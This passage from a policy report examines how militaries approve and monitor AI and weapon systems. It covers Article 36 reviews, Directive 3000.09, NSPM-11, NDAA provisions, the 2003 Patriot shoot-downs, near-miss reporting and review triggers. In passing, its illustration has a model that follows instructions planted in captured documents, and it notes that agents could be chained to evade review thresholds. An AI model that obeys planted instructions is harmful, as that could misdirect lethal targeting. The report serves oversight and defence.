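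Readiness criteria are also a kind of checklist, so a system can score well and still have many unknown hazards. A high score alone should therefore not be enough for approval. Approvers could reasonably refuse a system that scores badly, since a low score shows that evidence is missing.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians and others in wars between states, requires one kind of approval, a legal review of new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has reviewed the legality of its weapons under its own rules since 1974.

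Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with poison gas and blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether commanders can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use. The treaty that requires these reviews does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish the results. Relatively few states are known to review weapons systematically.

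Emerging risks are hard to judge from a legal review because a system can be lawful without being safe, and an official who takes "lawful" to mean "safe enough" has misunderstood the review. International law sets no maximum error rate for a classifier. A tool that mislabels 3 percent of vehicles could be lawful when careful analysts use it in open country, but very dangerous when the analysts are hurried.

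It is also debatable whether a decision-support system is a means of warfare. Stage B of the illustration is arguably only an office tool, because analysts and officers make every decision. A government that accepts this argument has no duty under Article 36 to review the system.

Cooper, Copeland and Sanders have proposed widening legal weapon reviews into risk reviews. This has practical advantages because states that already review weapons have staff, procedures and a fixed point in the purchasing process where a programme must stop for review. In the illustration, reviewers with this wider remit could examine how the analysts' workload affects errors, and could attach conditions, such as a minimum time per target, even if the tool is lawful without them.

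An official can accept a risk in exchange for a military benefit, but cannot waive a legal requirement. If the same report covers both legality and risk, a commander may start to treat a legal objection as one more item to weigh. Lawyers would also need to work with engineers and testers, because legal training does not prepare them to estimate how often a language model invents a fact. A state could address both problems by holding the legal and risk reviews together but recording separate decisions.

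### Directive 3000.09's two reviews

The Department of Defense's current Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
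| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the interface, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safeguards exist, and someone is monitoring changes in environment, data and use |
| Correction | No equivalent check | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves |
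| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The reprogramming check is the most useful one for unknown hazards because it tests whether the army could respond when surprises occur. It was easier to pass when autonomous systems ran on conventional code. Engineers can correct one rule in a program, but retraining a large model to stop one behaviour may change others, so even a quick correction may need lengthy testing.

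Under the directive, minimising failures means keeping unintended attacks to an "acceptable" level while still meeting the mission's objectives, rather than preventing every one. Officials decide what is acceptable in each case.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This is a good rule for new types of risk because such a change triggers new reviews even if nobody has identified the hazard. But the rule also gives programme managers a reason to ask for vague approvals, since a weapon approved for "temperate regions" will need another review sooner than one approved for "land operations".

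Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. None of the illustration's three stages would clearly need a senior review, because an officer signs every strike order.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits. It added a flowchart and a working group that advises programmes on whether they need a review.

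The process has little public record. In FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the revision, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered a full review. The directive was then about ten years old and had not yet been revised. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon gave no clear answer when asked again after the revision. The Pentagon may have built few weapons that needed a review, or programmes may have designed theirs to fit an exemption. Either way, the public cannot tell from experience whether these reviews catch problems.

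In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews. The directive's separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. A weapon covered by a waiver would therefore still have test results, but no senior official outside the programme would have to judge whether they were good enough.

### Memorandum 25 and its list of uses

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. A companion framework sorted American defence and intelligence agencies' uses of AI by purpose, regardless of whether the AI was part of a weapon.

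The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It also prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. If the stage B model had begun adding "no civilians nearby" to its summaries, those conditions would plausibly have applied, although Directive 3000.09 would have added no requirements.

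The framework allowed high-impact uses with safeguards. It described these as uses in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, for example to national security, rights or safety. It also listed specific uses, including identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Agencies had to assess the risks of each high-impact use, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance, and monitor it, but they could waive these practices.

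Agencies could add entries to both lists, but until they did, a new risk counted only if it fitted the general description. The phrase "principal basis" weakens that description, because an army could say that an officer's judgement is the principal basis for every strike, even if the officer approves a recommendation every few seconds.

### What NSPM-11 ordered instead

President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House ordered new documents to take their place:

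| Document | Who writes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews afterwards | The defence secretary | 90 days (3 September) |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the president's budget director | 90 days (3 September) |
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | Not specified | 90 days (3 September) |
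| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | The defence secretary and the directors of national intelligence and the National Security Agency | 120 days (3 October) |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence | 120 days (3 October) |

The old framework ended on the day of signing, so there was a gap of at least three months even if every agency met its deadline. Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's AI principles remained in force, but neither contains the framework's list of prohibited and high-impact uses.

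The new orders also contain some restrictions. NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions". Testers who took that phrase seriously would have to examine distribution shift as well as the conditions in the specification. The governance policy must also be consistent, to the extent appropriate, with M-25-21, the budget office's 2025 memorandum on civilian AI, which has its own category of high-impact uses and minimum practices. The new policy could therefore bring back something like the old list.

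As of early December 2026, three months after both were due, there appears to have been no public announcement of either the revised directive or the governance policy. Either may exist unannounced. The absence of the strategy and the test methods is less surprising, because White House officials had to review them before publication. Until a new text appears, the 2023 directive is the best guide to American practice, and it is too early to judge what the revision changes. Congress should hear before the public does, because a law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief its defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

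The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, who asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz, who was less concerned, told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields.

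A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive, but the text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who reads this phrase as requiring a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then act alone. The revision could remove this confusion and, as Just Security wanted, clarify the boundaries.

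Annual reviews may matter more than the first rewrite. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. But even a year between reviews may be too long. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months.

### What Congress requires

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to create a common way to assess its AI models. The head of the Pentagon's AI office leads a team that must set standards for performance, testing, documentation and security. The team must also set up a process for approving uses and decide how thorough an assessment should be, based on the risk of the model's "ultimate use".

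The Pentagon had to form the team by 1 June 2026. The framework is due a year later, and the team must finish assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems by 1 January 2028. If a supplier released a new version every 60 days, about nine versions would appear between the act's passage and the framework's deadline. Basumallik and colleagues accept that the task is difficult, but warn that such a long timetable could defeat the team's purpose. It is unclear how the framework will fit with NSPM-11's standard test methods, which were due eight months before the framework.

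A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it in a year, unless it is used only for research, development or testing. This threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much harm a system could do. If four officers at each of 100 headquarters used the stage C agent, it would have 400 users and would not count as major, while an office assistant that drafts emails for 600 people would. The number of users is still relevant, since a fault in a widely used system can do damage in many places. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users, and that the act leaves it unclear how the Pentagon should assess those.

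The Pentagon's existing oversight is thin. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, but they show that its principles do not always reach the people who write requirements.

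Section 1061 of the same act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon, and how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the section amends the permanent military code, so Congress does not have to renew the requirement each year.

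Basumallik and colleagues suggest repairing one gap in the section, which does not require a second notice if the Pentagon tells Congress that a waiver will last six months and then extends it. A larger gap is that the section requires notice only of waivers. If a programme decides that its weapon is semi-autonomous and so needs no senior review, it needs no waiver and Congress gets no notice. An earlier law does require annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

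Both chambers of Congress had drafted further rules for the fiscal 2027 act by July 2026. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping each use of force. The more detailed Senate version would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS observes that the Senate version does not explain what such judgement would look like. That version would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

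The Senate text does not mention the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive a review that the law required. Basumallik and colleagues cautioned that the final act could differ substantially from both versions.

There are good arguments for and against putting these rules into law. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive at will, and according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth's "any lawful use" order implies that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. But a detailed law may be even slower to change than a directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. Horowitz was relaxed about the new directive but still thought Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions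 to use force.

### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's defence ministry issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across British defence, not just in weapons, so it would cover all three stages of the illustration from the start. The ministry's main organisations must each appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and scrutiny is supposed to increase with a project's ethical risk.

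That gives people a way to report new types of risk. For example, an analyst who finds that the stage B model follows instructions in captured documents can take the problem to a named officer without first showing that the tool is a weapon. In the American system, raising the same problem under Directive 3000.09 could end in an argument about definitions.

Because JSP 936 is so broad, the same officer is also responsible for scheduling tools and translation software, and may have little time for any one of them. Its standard for human involvement is also no more precise than the American one. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. Neither phrase would settle a disagreement between two officers about whether three seconds per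 target is appropriate.

JSP 936, like the directive, is a ministry policy, so the ministry can revise or weaken it faster than Parliament could amend a law.

### A list, a threshold or a review of each case

A fair way to compare these designs is to apply them all to one change whose danger nobody has noticed. Suppose the army upgrades its tool from stage B to stage C, so the agent now chooses which pictures the officer sees, but no one has listed that as a hazard.

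| Design | American example | Does it catch the upgrade? | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | The 2024 framework | Perhaps, if officials agree that the agent is a "principal basis" for strikes | Adding an entry for agents that select evidence |
| Threshold | Section 1533 | No, because the agent has 400 users | Counting something other than users |
| Case-by-case review | Directive 3000.09 | Probably not, because the officer's signature keeps the tool outside the senior reviews | Widening the scope beyond autonomous weapons |

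The list has the most serious weakness for new risks, because someone can add a missing entry only after noticing the hazard. The other two designs can be repaired without knowing the hazard. A threshold could count what a system can do, and a reviewer who examines the stage C agent for any reason might find a problem that no rule mentions.

Reviewing every system is not realistic. The office has three filled posts. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, together they have about 14 hours for each of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses, or a little over three minutes for each of the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. The office is not supposed to review them all itself, but no plausible increase in staff would give it enough time to assess each agent properly.

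The best approach is therefore probably to review systems case by case once they cross a threshold of ability, which might be the power to move a machine, change another program's data, or choose the evidence behind a decision to use force. If 1 percent of the agents on GenAI.mil crossed that threshold in a year, ten reviewers would have 18 hours for each, enough to reject the obviously unsafe ones and send the rest for longer tests. Directive 3000.09 already contains much of the necessary review process, including the requirement to repeat the review after a substantial change.

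A short list of uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, should still be banned outright, with no review able to approve them. People already understand how severe the harm would be, so the case for these bans does not depend on anyone discovering a new type of risk. A flat ban is also harder for a commander in a hurry to argue away than a reviewer's judgement.

Units could evade an ability threshold by dividing the work among several agents. One agent might read captured documents and write notes, while another reads the notes and steers the drones. The agent that reads the documents would stay below the threshold, and reviewers might clear the one that steers the drones without learning where its notes come from. The army would have to apply the threshold to what the connected agents can do together.

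## Monitoring systems in service and reopening assessments

An approval is based on evidence about one version of a system, used in one way and in one setting. Years of service add to that evidence when the risk is familiar, such as aircraft losses, but evidence about an emerging risk can go out of date within weeks because the supplier replaces the model, the enemy adapts, or staff find new uses for the tool. The assessment therefore needs an expiry date, review triggers, or both. A review trigger is an event or measurement, chosen in advance, that reopens the assessment.

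Triggers only work if the army keeps the right records. For the target-recommendation tool in the illustration, these would include the model version, the inputs, each recommendation, the analyst's decision, and how long the analyst took. The army also needs the total number of recommendations, because ten bad ones in a month are much more alarming out of 200 than out of 20,000. Assessors need to record their assumptions at approval, because otherwise nobody can tell when one has failed.

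GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that Pentagon test policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely omit repeated testing and continuing user feedback. Defence officials rejected only one of its 13 recommendations outright, which was for the Navy to build continuing user feedback into its test plans.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A clock error kept the Patriot air-defence system from intercepting a Scud missile in 1991. The system returned to the Gulf for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer tracks objects on radar and classifies them as, for example, aircraft, ballistic missiles, or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It can recommend an attack or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

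On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Within two days, an American F-16's instruments indicated a hostile radar, and the pilot fired at the source, which turned out to be another Patriot battery. The strike damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

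In 2004, the British defence ministry published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery lacked its normal links to headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew had trained to recognise threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms, and they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

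A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units, so there were millions of possible encounters. If there were 2 million, two fatal errors would be a rate of one in a million, around the boundary of "improbable" in MIL-STD-882E. The task force thought largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war had more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

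The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. Either finding could have triggered a review, as could the decision to use Patriot in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

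The task force recommended giving operators more control, which required new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, judged in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the technical fixes had gone further than the changes in training. Ten days passed between the two fatal accidents, which was too little time to rewrite software but enough to restrict automatic firing. In Scharre's account, an officer in the second accident only ordered the launchers made ready, but they fired because automatic firing was on. Restricting it would have carried a risk, since real missiles were also coming.

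### Reporting near misses

Civil aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of an accident that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a ridge west of Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

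NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the American aviation regulator since 1976. It differs from the way American forces investigate accidents:

| | Civil aviation's confidential system | American military accident investigations |
|---|---|---|
| What people report | Near misses, mistakes and hazards, voluntarily | Accidents above set levels of injury or cost, as a duty |
| Who receives it | NASA, which has no power to punish pilots | The service's own safety organisation |
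| Protection | NASA removes names, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days | Investigators can promise witnesses that their statements will not lead to discipline |
| Who learns from it | Anyone, through a public database and bulletins | Mostly the services, because the safety reports stay internal |

The Air Force also has a confidential reporting scheme for aircrews, modelled on those of the airlines. The larger gap for military AI is in which events count as reportable. If an analyst rejects a recommendation to strike a school, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so the event meets no threshold based on injury or cost, even though it may be the best warning the army will get. The Department of Defense promised in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that users and developers would have clear ways to report concerns, but that promise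 does not oblige anyone to record near misses.

An analyst could write a useful report on the stage B tool in five minutes, giving the model version, the recommendation, what was wrong with it, and how they noticed. The report should go to a safety office outside the analyst's chain of command, because the commander may have asked for the tool or set the pace that caused the mistake. Protection for analysts who report should cover honest errors, including approvals they regret, but not deliberate breaches of the rules.

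Voluntary reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate. If one headquarters files 30 reports in a month and another files two, the first may have a worse problem or more honest staff. If an army ranked commanders by the number of reports their headquarters filed, staff would soon file fewer reports.

### The incident repository in the fiscal 2027 act

By July, both chambers' drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act had provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Senate committee's version would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, Arms Control Today reports. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, which investigators would need to work out why a near miss happened. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the systems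 work against adaptive enemies, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Part of the Senate text comes from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. Quiver Quantitative, which summarises legislation, describes the bill's repository as a way to identify weaknesses in autonomous weapons and improve later designs and training. A repository limited to autonomous weapons would miss all three stages of the illustration because an officer signs every strike order.

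The proposals had not become law by early December. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. A bill text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section headed "Test and evaluation repository". Judging by its heading, the section concerns testing and would not replace a record of failures in service.

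Without such a record, Congress has to ask about failures one at a time. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers told defence officials that putting adoption ahead of governance may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. Agencies also miss some lessons from their purchases. After reviewing 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Pentagon, GAO recommended in 2026 that each agency require its officials to collect lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

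### Triggers for the illustration

An army could attach the following triggers to its approval of the target-recommendation tool. A theatre is a region where forces operate.

| Trigger | Example | What assessors redo | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed model | The supplier replaces the language model | Tests of the summaries and of planted instructions | Keep the old version |
| A new tool | The agent gains control of the drones' sensors | The whole search for hazards | Leave the new ability switched off |
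| A new theatre | The headquarters moves from summer farmland to a town in winter | Classifier tests on local pictures, and a check of the building records | Analysts open every picture |
| A near miss | An officer stops a strike on a farmyard just as a family walks into it | The path that led to the draft, and similar past drafts | Suspend strikes on that type of target |
| A finding made elsewhere | An ally learns that wet netting hides vehicles from the same classifier | The ally's test | Continue, with a warning to analysts |

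The triggers for reopening an assessment depend on different people. A technician has to install a new model, so the army can build the review into the installation. A move to a new theatre is harder to catch because the commander who orders it is thinking about the campaign, and the software will run as before. A near miss leads to a reassessment only if someone reports it.

The army depends on people outside it to report findings made elsewhere. A bipartisan bill could help by creating new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If a supplier told the Pentagon about a fault found by a civilian customer, the army would have a reason to retest before the same fault appeared in a headquarters.

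Each trigger also needs someone responsible for deciding whether an event is serious enough to reopen the assessment. The programme manager has the most to lose from a review, so a safety officer outside the programme is a better choice, provided that the officer can restrict the tool without first having to persuade others.

### Sixty rejections, then eight

Measurements can also serve as triggers, but they are often harder to interpret than events. In a hypothetical case, analysts using stage B reject 60 of their first 500 recommendations (12 percent) because the target or summary is wrong or the picture is too old. Some weeks later, they reject only 8 of 200 (4 percent).

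To see whether chance could explain the fall, assessors can divide it by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ is 0.12, *p*₂ is 0.04, and *p* is the combined rate, 68 out of 700 or about 0.097. The standard error is 0.025, so *z* is about 3.2. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 800 comparisons.

Something has therefore almost certainly changed, but the calculation cannot tell the army what. The model may be making fewer mistakes, or the analysts may be catching fewer of them. In the exercise before approval, analysts caught 34 of 40 planted errors, or 85 percent. If they caught real errors at the same rate during the first 500 recommendations, and never rejected a good one, about 71 of the 500 were wrong. The two explanations for the later figures then look like this:

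| | First 500 | Next 200, if the model improved | Next 200, if checking weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 71 | 9 | 28 |
| Rejected | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Accepted by mistake | 11 | 1 | 20 |

A dashboard that showed only rejections would show the same number for both of the last two columns. A commander would probably welcome the fall in rejections, although it could mean that 20 wrong targets go forward instead of one.

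The army can tell the two explanations apart by planting errors, because it then knows how many there are to catch. Over several weeks, supervisors add 40 wrong recommendations to the queue without telling the analysts which they are. The analysts should still catch about 34 if only the model has changed, but about 11 if only the checking has weakened. A result of 12 would be far too low to be a chance drop from 34. A result of 30 would be ambiguous, because a drop that small could easily be chance with only 40 planted errors.

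Both explanations can be true at once. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A better model makes errors rarer, so analysts may become worse at finding those that remain. This is consistent with the earlier evidence on automation bias, and it means the army should not plant errors so often that they stop being rare.

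Airport security services test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Testing a targeting system this way is more dangerous because a planted target could lead to a real strike. Separate software would have to block every planted target before it reached a strike order, and some commanders would still reasonably refuse to run the test on a live system.

They could instead have a second analyst recheck a sample of accepted recommendations. In a sample of 60, the second analyst should find about six errors if checking has weakened, and probably none or one if the model has improved. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would produce similar evidence by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years, but it would exempt missile defence, one of Patriot's main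 uses.

### What GAO found in ten projects

The best public evidence on whether the Pentagon monitors its AI comes from GAO's review of ten AI use cases, published on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts of the department surveyed as the five main armed services, three defence and intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes.

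| Question about the use case | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do its requirements match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |

The seven who expected monitoring were mostly describing plans, which can fail for lack of tools. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have had simple projects or may not have looked hard. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were also at an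 early stage. She described the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo, as something the department has signalled people should implement, not as binding instructions.

The office that is supposed to help had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Pentagon had authorised the posts, including one for an ethicist, in 2023, but officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had in that period. The department had still not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan by April 2026.

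GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staffing shortage. NPR reports that the Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

GAO's ten cases were not a random sample, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent across the department's projects. Officials also thought the department had more AI use cases than the 378 it had reported.

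The survey also ended 14 months before publication and four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it contains no evidence about the agents that staff have since built there. The staffing figures are the more reliable part of the review because they are more recent and do not depend on the survey sample.

### Fixed dates and false alarms

An annual review is easy to schedule and unlikely to be forgotten. NSPM-11 orders one for Directive 3000.09, and an army could require the same for each system. But if a problem appears at a random point in the year, the next review will come six months later on average. If the headquarters in the example receives 50 recommendations a week and its checking has weakened as in the table, about 130 wrong ones would get through before the review. A trigger that detected the change after four weeks would cut this to about 20.

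The more sensitive a trigger is, the more false alarms it causes. Suppose the army checks five measures for a tool every week and opens a review whenever one of them reaches a level that normal variation produces one time in 20. It would make 260 checks a year and should expect 13 false alarms. Across 378 AI uses, that would be nearly 5,000 a year. Staff who have investigated many false alarms are also likely to assume the next alarm is false.

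If the army sets a stricter threshold and waits for a *z* of 3, each tool should produce only about one false alarm every three years, but warnings would come later. With 50 recommendations a week, even a week with no rejections would give a *z* of only 2.6 against the first 500, so a weekly check of the rejection rate could never set off the alarm. The army would have to combine several weeks of data, as in the comparison of 500 recommendations with 200.

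A graded response makes a sensitive threshold more practical. The first alarm might lead only to a recheck of 60 accepted recommendations, which one analyst could do in a day or two. The army would restrict the tool only if the analyst found a problem. Some events should lead to restrictions without a recheck. After a strike on friendly forces, for example, a commander should limit automatic functions at once, unless doing so would leave people exposed to an attack already under way.

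A scheduled review is still worth having because triggers can miss slow change. If the rejection rate falls by half a percentage point a month, no month will look unusual compared with the last. A reviewer who compares the latest figures with those in the original approval would see the whole fall. The reviewer can also reopen questions that the assessors could not answer at the time, even if nothing has triggered a review.

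An expiry date is a stronger safeguard than a review date. If nobody carries out a scheduled review, the tool normally stays in use, whereas an approval that expires makes the tool's users press for the review. That matters in a department where three people staff an office meant for ten. But an approval could lapse in the middle of a battle and leave a headquarters without software it depends on. A named commander could be allowed to extend it for 30 days, but each extension should count as a new risk acceptance, with the unanswered questions attached. Otherwise, repeated extensions could quietly keep a 90-day approval in force for years.

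## International rules for risks not yet defined

An army can reopen its own risk assessment when a model changes or a near miss is discovered, but it cannot make another country's army do the same. That requires an agreement between governments, and they have to write it before anyone can describe some of the risks it should cover. International law has four designs for such rules, which differ in how much negotiators must know about the risks when they sign.

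| Design | What states must agree on in advance | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named weapon | A description of the weapon | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| Definition by purpose | The use they want to prevent | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
| Duty of conduct | How armed forces must behave, whatever they use | Legal reviews of new weapons, 1977 |
| Confidence-building measure | What to tell each other, and when | US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972 |

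### Bans on named weapons

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Germany's defenders argued that cylinders are not projectiles. The argument was weak because a separate Hague rule banned poison in general, but the narrow wording of the 1899 declaration made it possible.

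A ban on a specific weapon can still work if it comes early and the weapon is easy to describe. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts especially harmful weapons, banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet fielded them on a large scale. The negotiators knew how these lasers damage the eye, and armies could keep the lasers they valued more, such as range finders.

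The closest proposal for military AI comes from the ICRC (2026), which wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would address a danger already well understood. It would not affect a language model that gives a government bad advice in a crisis. It also would not affect any of the three stages of the illustration, because an officer signs every strike order in them.

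In 2021 the ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban is better suited to unknown risks because it is based on what people don't know about a weapon. A weapon could become lawful as its users learn more about it, and unlawful again after an update. Deciding what counts as sufficient is difficult because the army that wants the weapon would normally make that decision.

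### The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Under it, a waterworks may own tonnes of chlorine, but one barrel dropped from a helicopter onto a village is a chemical weapon.

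The convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. The ban itself also covers chemicals that are not on these lists. This mattered in March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok family in secret, and it was not on the schedules, but the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use as a weapon.

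In November 2019, the convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, the first such change since the treaty took effect in 1997. They adopted one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia, which denied any part in the attack. The additions took effect in June 2020, almost three decades after a Russian chemist exposed the programme in 1992, though the convention's general ban had covered the agents from the start.

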